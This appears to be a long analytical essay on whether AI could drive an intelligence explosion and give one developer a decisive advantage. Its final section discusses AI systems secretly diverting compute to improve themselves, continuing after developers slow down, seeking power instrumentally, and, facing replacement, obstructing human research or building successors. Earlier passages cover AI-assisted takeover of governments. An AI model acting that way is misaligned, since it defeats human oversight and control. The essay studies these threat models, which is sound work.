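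The outcome depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, progress explodes as the usual equation implies. If it falls behind the workforce but still improves faster than AI technology as a whole, progress explodes more slowly. If it improves more slowly than AI technology as a whole, automation speeds up progress, but only to a steady rate.

AI systems that do research should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy starts out knowing what the others know, and it can read their experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects a large but limited jump in useful research when AI systems take over the work. But copies of the same model currently share the same biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

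There is little evidence on how well teams of agents work, and it does not give much reason to expect a firm limit. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis by Ord, who found that using ten times as many agents is worth about as much as giving a single agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. If that held at every size, a thousandfold increase in agents would be worth a 27- to 125-fold increase in tokens. Ord had hoped that agents would work together less well. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the result may make an intelligence explosion more likely.

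But the loss might not stay constant as teams grow, and Trammell disputes the standard models' assumption that it does. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating each other's work, and how much larger it can get with better coordination tools.

### Data and feedback

AI systems learn fastest when a computer can check their work. A model can write and attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and developers can train the next model on the answers that pass. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares this with the development of self-driving cars, which has taken decades because safety and practical problems limit how quickly the cars can learn from each attempt.

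Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow AI research down. The field seems better supplied with data than most, since computers can test code and AI companies employ the experts. But researchers learn from experience how to design an experiment, judge whether an idea is promising or run an enormous data centre, and they write down little of what they know. Some of the studies a model would need to learn from haven't happened yet. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects many such delays to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

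Makers of training data already face a version of this problem. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds simulated tasks that AI developers use for reinforcement learning. It needs expert attackers to help teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and the supply of such experts is limited. McIntyre warns that going too fast would produce "slop".

Davidson expects AI researchers to overcome a shortage of data by finding a way to learn from much less of it. Such methods must be possible, because a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. If a model could quickly pick up law, computer games and drug discovery from mostly artificial data, it would probably learn other skills quickly too. Developers might then need only a little real-world data to confirm this. Forethought looked for a data bottleneck strong enough to stop an intelligence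 explosion from accelerating, but doubted that any of the candidates it found would do so.

Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding new approaches to learning. If he is right, Davidson's solution would arrive late, just when companies needed it most. But both sides described much the same eventual outcome to Transformer, and they disagree mainly about whether it would take months or many years.

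### Growth spurts

AI systems will probably get better at some parts of AI development long before others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a burst of fast progress that then dies out. They consider a process with two costs that add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

Here *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two parts, and *A* is the efficiency of the whole. The compute each needs is 1 divided by its efficiency. Suppose a round of reinforcement learning takes 100 units of compute, 50 to generate the model's practice attempts and 50 to adjust its weights. AI agents keep halving the compute needed to generate attempts but can't reduce the compute needed to adjust the weights.

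| Halvings so far | Adjusting weights | Generating attempts | Total | Overall gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33× |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.20× |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 1.11× |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 1.06× |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0 | 50 | – |

Practice attempts initially use 50 percent of the total compute, so agents that improve only this part can at most double overall efficiency, however quickly they work. A small improvement in one part helps in proportion to that part's share of the total, and halving the compute used for practice attempts four times reduces their share to 6 percent.

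A temporary burst of progress could easily look like the start of an explosion. If the agents could improve 90 of the 100 units, each of the first three halvings would raise overall efficiency by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. If each halving also took half as long as the one before, progress would accelerate sharply. The total gain would still be limited to tenfold unless the agents learned to improve the last ten units.

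METR has seen agents run out of improvements in this way. It asked them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. When people do this work, each 1 percent of extra speed costs about $2,500 in labour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress then slowed much faster than people's and nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. METR published this in July 2026, and newer models may get further before they stall. But if they still stall, running more of them for longer won't help much.

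Progress could resume if AI systems turned to improving whichever part of AI development had come to use the most resources. A series of growth spurts in different parts might then add up to lasting acceleration. The hardest parts to improve are likely to be those that take a lot of resources to check, such as a model's basic design, where compute for experiments also matters most.

### Narrow gains and broad capability

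Even without any of these obstacles, the loop might improve only some AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which determine how useful AI is in the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. A company's AI could keep getting better at optimising software without becoming much better at managing a factory or negotiating a treaty.

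They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near future. A narrow acceleration would probably help most with work that computers can check, including mathematics and programming. Breaking into computer systems also has a clear test of success, so even a narrow acceleration could give the system's owner a good deal of power. The gains might also spread, because an AI system being optimized only to score well on a test could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help it with almost everything.

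AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that narrow gains are enough even to keep the loop going. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that an intelligence explosion relies on three assumptions: AI systems can keep improving themselves, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but with enough friction that all three assumptions fail. As a company uses more agents and compute, he expects a larger share of their work to be repetition.

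Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, mainly because agents are good at improving a single score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text more accurately is not necessarily more useful to the people who use it. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that understanding intelligence becomes harder with every advance.

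The answer depends on what the line measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an AI that gained the same number of points every year would rise in a straight line while its effective compute grew exponentially. METR's later finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before counts against a straight line on that index, but it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind of work Lambert expects AI to improve quickly. Agents that improved many qualities of a model at once, in ways users noticed, would be better evidence against him.

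### Whether the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam (2026), a science fiction author who is usually optimistic about technology, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Smith (2026) summarizes Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. When Naam wrote in September, he also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

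Naam's estimate is much lower than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses. They estimate that each capability point raises research productivity by 9 percent, though they think this is probably too high. The loop needs 15 percent, so on their figures it falls short by a factor of less than two. In their model, Naam's range would mean that research became only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This is close to the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey, so Naam's figure is believable, at least as an average for 2025 and early 2026.

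His observation that nothing was accelerating has held up less well, because METR reported its twofold estimate six weeks later. Salvaggio notes that this report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is coming, find that AI progress has accelerated. According to Smith, however, they conclude that each unit of progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

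An explosion is still possible even if research costs rise. The growth equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and AI researchers, unlike human ones, would cost less with every gain in efficiency.

Checking a new training method requires training a model, which could slow AI's progress in AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that models will soon advance in this field as they have in mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to connect ideas from different fields, and that its results are just as easy to check. That last claim is true of a faster kernel, but much less so of a new training method.

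Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with the sceptics that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful in ordinary jobs, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. Naam points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### Which obstacles would prevent acceleration

If the stock of chips is fixed, three things could prevent lasting acceleration. Labour might be unable to replace experiments that must get bigger as the largest models do. Companies might fail to coordinate ever more AI researchers. Or AI might remain unable to do some essential part of AI development. None would rule out a large jump in the speed of research when automation arrives. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that better AI earns money for more chips, which would gradually loosen the limit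 on experiments.

Long training runs would only delay acceleration, as long as developers could keep shortening them. A shortage of data would probably also only delay it, by months if Davidson is right and by years if Reed is. If the loop produced only a growth spurt, the gain would be limited to twofold or tenfold in the examples above, until AI systems learned to improve the remaining part. The difference between narrow and broad capability might not slow the loop, but it could leave a company with extraordinary software and little advantage in work that computers can't check.

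## Whether the gains would stay with one system

Even a loop that overcame all these obstacles would put one developer far ahead only if its rivals didn't make the same gains soon afterwards. Rivals can hire people who know a method, work it out for themselves or steal it. But even if every developer knows a method, the one with the most chips gains the most from it.

### When everyone gets the gain

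*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability. The *performance effect* is that each developer can train a better model on the same budget, so the developer with the largest budget usually reaches new capabilities first.

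Suppose three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. None of them can afford to train a model that can run a research project on its own, which would cost $3 billion with current methods. Efficiency then rises tenfold several times, and all three developers share each gain. The table shows how much each developer would have to spend with current methods to match what its budget would then buy.

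| Gains so far | $1 billion budget | $100 million budget | $10 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| One tenfold gain | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Two tenfold gains | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Three tenfold gains | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

The largest developer can train the research model after one gain, the middle one after two and the smallest after three. After the third gain, the largest can train a model that would once have cost a trillion dollars, and it still has ten times the effective compute of the middle developer.

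The middle developer gets the research model one year after the largest developer if efficiency rises tenfold a year, and just over two years after if it rises threefold a year. Faster progress that everyone shares therefore shortens the wait for followers, but it doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in effective compute.

Leaders have also raised their budgets. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3.

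If performance on a task has a ceiling, followers can catch up. Computers could read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a larger budget has made almost no difference on that task since. A leader can still keep its position after losing its technical advantage, for example if customers have built their work around its products. In a contest with one winner, such as a lawsuit or a race between trading programs, a slightly better model may take most of the reward.

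The example assumes that all developers get the same gains. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leading developer with better models and more chips could run more and better automated researchers, which might raise its efficiency further. It would then have both better methods and more compute than its rivals.

### What acceleration does to a lead

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival when AI takes over its research and makes its progress ten times as fast. In the next four months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in forty months at the old pace. The rival then reaches the point where the leader automated its research, and speeds up tenfold too. From then on, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of progress, but the rival needs only four months to cover it.

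If progress keeps accelerating, a four-month lead gives a growing advantage. The table below uses the growth equation and the same three values of *r*, the returns to research, as the earlier table of doublings. The leader and its rival have the same number of chips and follow the same path, with the rival four months behind. The leader's first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
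|---|---|---|---|
| After four months | 1.23× | 1.26× | 1.28× |
| After the leader's fifth doubling | 2.4× | 1.26× | 1.11× |
| After the leader's tenth doubling | 17× | 1.26× | 1.05× |

At *r* = 2, a short lead eventually becomes enormous, but most central estimates of *r* are closer to 1. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, the leader would be only about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival after ten doublings. A short lead would become large only if returns to research stayed high through many doublings.

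The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has changed his mind about how long an AI project's lead would last. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that one project could pull far enough ahead to take over, even if AI progress sped up gradually across the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew a central step of that argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

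Suppose a company has 40 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a month, so it is four months behind. If published research and tools that anyone can buy make both companies ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a month and can gain the same 40 in 12 days. To stay four months ahead, the company would need 400 private ideas.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks therefore depends on how much of the acceleration comes from research the leader keeps private. If the leader's own AI researchers produce the acceleration and the leader doesn't share their results, the rival has to repeat the work. If most of it comes from shared discoveries, the lead shrinks as the field speeds up. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

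Even a company with secret methods could lose its lead if a rival got more chips. A rival with three times as many chips could run three times as many AI researchers and might overtake the leader even if it started later. The rival could get those chips quickly by renting them from a cloud provider, but the leader could also use its higher income to outbid everyone else for chips. An early limit to software improvement would help followers too, because the leader would stop at the limit and a rival four months behind on the same path would catch up.

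### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on how fast capabilities spread comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it counted back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When it instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

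The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute under the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use.

Two models in Epoch AI's data illustrate the access effect. GPT-5 scored 150, and less than six months later, in January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the compute needed would take about a year to fall that far. Moonshot may have needed less time because it learned from other companies' models, or the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may be too high.

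Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven.

A model can also match an older one and still be behind the frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, equalled GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier on a different index. By then, Claude Fable 5 was nine points ahead. Open models are still good enough to compete for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue (*Are Open Models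 Catching Up?*).

In Epoch AI's May data, no company had a clear lead among released models, and the leader's closest rivals were other closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, with widely overlapping margins of error. All three came out between February and April.

Epoch AI warns that it may be understating the gap, because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models and because open models tend to do worse on private tests. A company can use a new model for research before outsiders know it exists. If it did so for three months before release, a rival four months behind the released model would really be seven months behind. If progress were ten times faster than before, those three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the old pace.

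### How methods spread

AI companies have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think better methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, but also through leaks and independent discovery.

Outsiders can also get capabilities without learning the methods behind them. They can pay to use a model, and some developers let customers train it further. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, it can't take them back. Spies or competitors might steal unpublished weights. A thief who stole the weights of an automated researcher could have it look for the leader's other methods, but would need enough chips to run many copies.

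A company that wanted to keep its lead could stop publishing its research and stop selling its best models. Kokotajlo imagined that leading companies would "go quiet" and rely on money from investors or governments, as DeepMind had relied on its parent company. That would be harder now, because the leading companies need customers to help pay for their computing. A company could instead sell an older model and keep the newest for its own researchers.

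Kokotajlo doesn't expect spying to speed up as much as research would, since spies would still have to work through people and institutions. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but took another four years to build its own. If stealing and applying a method took a year, a leader working at ten times the old pace would make what used to be ten years of progress in that time. On the other hand, Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo argues that one company has far fewer secrets to guard than a whole economy.

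### Software alone, or chips as well

The number of others who share the gains also depends on what AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, compares an intelligence explosion driven by software with ones that also need better chips, or more chips.

| AI improves | Longest delay | Who controls progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models, which takes months | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
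| Software and chip technology | Putting new designs into factories and printing the chips, which takes many months | Also the chip industry, especially in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building new factories, which takes years | Also mining, construction and energy companies, in many countries including China and the Gulf states |

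A software explosion could concentrate power the most, because one company could run it on chips it already had. If it went far enough, one country or even one company might get well ahead of everyone else. Once progress required new chips, the leader would depend on suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Those companies and their governments could bargain with the leader or supply its rivals.

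The intelligence explosions that would spread power most widely are also the ones Forethought considers most likely to accelerate. It very roughly estimates the chance of acceleration at 50 percent with software improvements alone, 75 percent if chip technology also improves, and 90 percent if AI can also expand chip production. An explosion that needed new factories might favour countries that build quickly, and Forethought thinks authoritarian states could have an advantage in doing so. Power could therefore be spread among more countries, with authoritarian states holding more of it.

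An intelligence explosion could also begin in software and then spread to chips. In one scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Rivals would then have time to copy the methods, and whoever could build chips fastest would have the advantage. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in developing and producing chips before progress slows. The leader would be more likely to keep its lead in this case, but it would still need factories, materials and energy.

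### From capability to power

Like Bostrom, Kokotajlo defines a decisive advantage as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". A company with such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

Kokotajlo uses military history to estimate how large the lead would have to be. He thinks that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world in technology could have conquered it. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. At ten times the old pace, a four-month lead would be far too short, since it would equal only 40 months of progress at the old pace. At a hundred times, it would equal 33 years, which would be enough, provided that weapons and industry had sped up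 as much as AI software.

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could get that far ahead. He rejects the idea of a "local explosion", in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big improvement to its AI's design and rapidly gets ahead of everyone else (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). When Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated the idea in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that economic history is a poor guide, because human brains kept the same basic design throughout it, whereas an AI could redesign itself.

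Hanson thinks that most innovation comes from many small improvements by many contributors. According to notes of a conversation with him, published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he expects intelligence to be fragmented, as the economy is divided into industries. Google's software, for example, gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but the gain was small compared with the world economy. In his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, he adds that few technologies advance in sudden jumps, improve many abilities at once or stay secret within one project for long, and that fewer still do all three.

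Later developments have weakened parts of this argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, but general-purpose models have since improved at programming, mathematics and many other tasks at the same time. The leading developers also have tens of billions of dollars to spend, unlike the small team in his example. But the best released models have similar scores, which fits his view that nobody keeps a large advantage for long.

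In reply to objections like Hanson's, Kokotajlo argues that a leader can know more than any rival even if it makes only a small share of the discoveries, because it can use everyone's public ideas as well as its own private ones. Rivals could pool their secrets against it, but he expects that to be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people working closely together.

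Producing more than the rest of the world would be harder than knowing more than any one rival. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. He thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to lose their own to it.

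Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion. Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure alone, so it could reach $10 trillion by becoming about 250 times as productive. Another participant objected that a project wouldn't need to dominate the whole economy, because overpowering the main armies might be enough.

A company might also gain power by taking over a government instead of fighting one. Kokotajlo imagines this happening through AI-assisted lobbying and political activism, possibly directed by AI systems that already control the company. In the same reading-group discussion, he compared this with the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred soldiers overthrew empires of millions with the help of local rebels. An AI could likewise recruit human allies or advise one side in a human war.

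Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none can vastly out-think and out-act the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. People with secret access to a company's best models could use them to persuade key officials. If AI later ran much of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. Fear of falling behind could also lead rivals to attack before the leader had won.

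Chan and colleagues also see reasons these checks might survive. Rivals could get the same capabilities soon afterwards, and AI might help defenders more than attackers in some fields.

### Delays in the physical world

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI would speed up research most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. A company with a four-month lead in software could spend all four months waiting for a laboratory or a factory.

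These delays would give rivals time to catch up, but institutions that might restrain the leader also work slowly. In 2020, advisers to the US drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, partly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If it had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

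A leader would therefore have its best chances in work that needs neither laboratories nor factories, such as hacking, financial trading and persuasion. Followers could also do damage in these areas. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model that trailed the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A rival with such a model could threaten a leader's computer systems, though it might not be able to protect its own.

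## Whether an AI system would choose to improve itself

People could use the computing capacity freed by efficiency gains to improve an AI system, or the system could divert that capacity to improving itself without being asked. At present, people decide how it is used. OpenAI's staff told GPT-5.6 Sol to cut its own running costs, and people at Anthropic supervise the research that Claude leads.

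The first route is enough to create much of the danger, since even obedient models could give their owner a decisive advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that each leading American developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

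The second route affects who ends up with the power and whether anyone can stop the process. People who set the share of capacity used for self-improvement can also lower it, and a government can order them to. A system that could take capacity for itself might go on improving after its developer had decided to slow down. The system, rather than the developer, might then hold any decisive advantage.

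A system that secretly diverted computing capacity would still have to outdo its developer. If a company spent 20 percent of its capacity on research and an agent secretly took 1 percent, the agent would have a twentieth as much computing for research, and the company would probably build the better model first. While a company is improving its models as fast as it can, a system could get itself improved just by doing its job. Secret self-improvement makes more sense if the company has slowed down, or if a different successor would serve the system's goals better than the one its developer is building.

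### Why almost any goal might lead to it

Those who expect systems to take the second route usually argue that greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess robot, which will play better in every later game if it makes its algorithms more efficient. More computing power would also help, and a robot that values only chess has no reason to care whom it takes it from.

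Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into a general thesis, which he called *instrumental convergence*. With his qualifications included, the argument has five premises:

1. The system has a goal that extends into the future, and it chooses the actions it predicts will best achieve that goal.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system wouldn't necessarily have goals that made it restrain itself.
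3. More resources and greater ability would help with almost any goal.
4. The system is intelligent enough to recognise this.
5. The benefit of getting them is greater than the cost.

If all five hold, systems with very different goals would seek the same things. Bostrom's examples include algorithms that let a system think faster on the same hardware, which is a gain in compute efficiency.

The third premise has few exceptions. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) mentions one, a system whose goal is to turn itself off. The first premise is weaker. A model whose only goal is to complete its current request has no use for abilities it would gain next month, and designers can try to keep its goals that limited by giving it short, bounded tasks.

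The fifth premise depends on how much work the system has left. Suppose it could spend two hours improving its own software and then work 1.25 times as fast. A five-hour task would take four hours plus the two hours of preparation, so the system would lose an hour. A hundred-hour task would take 82 hours, including preparation. The system would break even on a ten-hour task and save more time on longer ones, so the incentive to improve itself grows as companies give AI systems longer tasks.

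A system with a modest goal could still seek resources endlessly. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use more computing to check that it counted correctly. If each check catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors, the chance of a mistake might fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent. Each check achieves less than the one before, so even a small downside to using more computing would eventually make the system stop. But if there is no downside and it has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep going.

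Philosophers disagree about how much the argument predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the argument but thinks it may predict little in most cases, because what counts as more power can depend on the goal. For example, a chess robot would gain more from chips, and a paper-clip maker more from steel. The argument predicts more about a system that is close to gaining near-absolute power. Bostrom similarly thinks a system has the strongest reason to improve itself when it has few limits on its goals and could become the first superintelligence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the thesis don't establish a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophic risk.

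### Why a system might refuse

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, states the standard view that if AIs can improve themselves, "they probably will". The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the premises behind this view but draws the opposite conclusion. Salib argues that people have reason to fear building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make it share their goals, and that an AI that can't align its successor has the same reason not to build one. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it feels anything.

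Suppose a system that makes paper clips, AI1, builds a more capable system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different goal, such as collecting steel, AI2 might dismantle the hardware that AI1 runs on. If AI1 instead gives AI2 a copy of its own goal, but each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, AI1 has to compete with a stronger system for the same metal.

AI1 could try to avoid this by having both systems share one measure of success. Salib argues that even a shared measure might fail because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected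 all the keys, although half were useless.

In the same way, AI1's training might have taught it to value bending metal into paper clips, while AI2's training, with the same measure of success, taught it to value casting them. AI2 would make more paper clips, but AI1 would have no reason to value cast ones. AI1 couldn't simply copy its real goal into AI2, because that goal exists only as a pattern in billions of weights that neither people nor AI1 can interpret. Retraining itself would carry the same risk as building a separate system, because the retrained version might have new goals. Salib points out in a reply on the AI Alignment Forum that it would then want to keep them.

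Omohundro had also recognised this danger in his talk. He concluded that AI systems would study themselves carefully before making changes, and he thought it hopeless to try to stop them from improving themselves. Salib thinks they would wait before improving themselves.

Whether AI systems wait to improve themselves depends on the order in which they learn to do three things: improve themselves, recognise the danger, and align a successor with their own goals. In three of the six possible orders, they can align a successor before they can recognise the danger, so they never need to pause. Salib thinks it much more likely that they will learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve themselves, and then to align a successor. He reasons that most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts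 that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs. People would then have time to solve alignment first.

The Institute for Law & AI reposted Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* in August 2026, but the text dates from May 2024 and uses GPT-4 as its example of a leading model. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has since sped up. This is consistent with Salib's argument, because he expected that people might push ahead regardless and limited his claim to systems that pursue goals of their own. But he reported that GPT-4 could explain why one AI might fear another, and later models still help to build their successors when people ask them to. Perhaps they have no lasting goals of the kind he assumes, or they give more weight to instructions. Either explanation would also weaken the case for expecting today's models to improve themselves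 unasked.

### Where Salib's argument may fail

Some improvements, such as a faster kernel, don't change a model's weights and so don't change its goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be relatively safe for the system, although a very large speed-up might change how it behaved. In his forum replies, he grants that some other improvements are also less risky, but doubts they would transform what a system can do.

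The limits on this kind of engineering support his view. The chip in the earlier example delivers 32 percent of its maximum output, so perfect scheduling and perfect kernels would together give only about a threefold gain. The larger gains come from better training methods and data, but a system can benefit from them only through training, which might change its goals.

But running on more chips wouldn't change a system's goals. It could accept Salib's argument, refuse to build a successor, and still have a reason to take computing power to run more copies of itself. Salib replies that copies might become competitors if each copy's goal concerned only its own work, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. The original could reduce both risks by deleting each copy once it finished its task.

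Salib agrees that a system able to align its successors would improve itself without pausing. This would be dangerous for people, because the system would give its successors its own goals rather than people's. He is reassured that if alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon too. But an AI might be able to preserve a simple goal more easily than people could specify everything they value.

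A system also wouldn't need to be certain that its successor shared its goal. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of achieving the goal by itself, a successor with the same goal would have a 90 percent chance, and a successor with a different goal would have none. Building the successor improves the odds if it has more than a one in three chance of sharing the goal. If the developer is about to replace the system, leaving it only a 5 percent chance by itself, the successor needs only about a 6 percent chance of sharing the goal. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models and sees this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for them to risk building a successor.

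A system that doesn't care about its own survival might still refuse to build a successor. Salib's argument depends only on the system caring whether something will keep pursuing its goal. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents, which can copy themselves or switch hardware, might value the survival of their goals more than that of any particular copy. The argument fails for a system whose goal is the improvement itself. If training taught a system to value high scores on capability tests, it would have no reason to care what else its successor valued. Among many systems with different goals, those that didn't mind their goals changing would have the least reason to wait, so they might improve themselves first.

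Competition creates a similar problem, because a system that waits could lose to one that doesn't. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people do. They might show one another their code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do, and there might be only a few of them at first. He also suggests that two outcomes may be stable. Either everyone builds more capable AI for protection against everyone else's, or nobody does.

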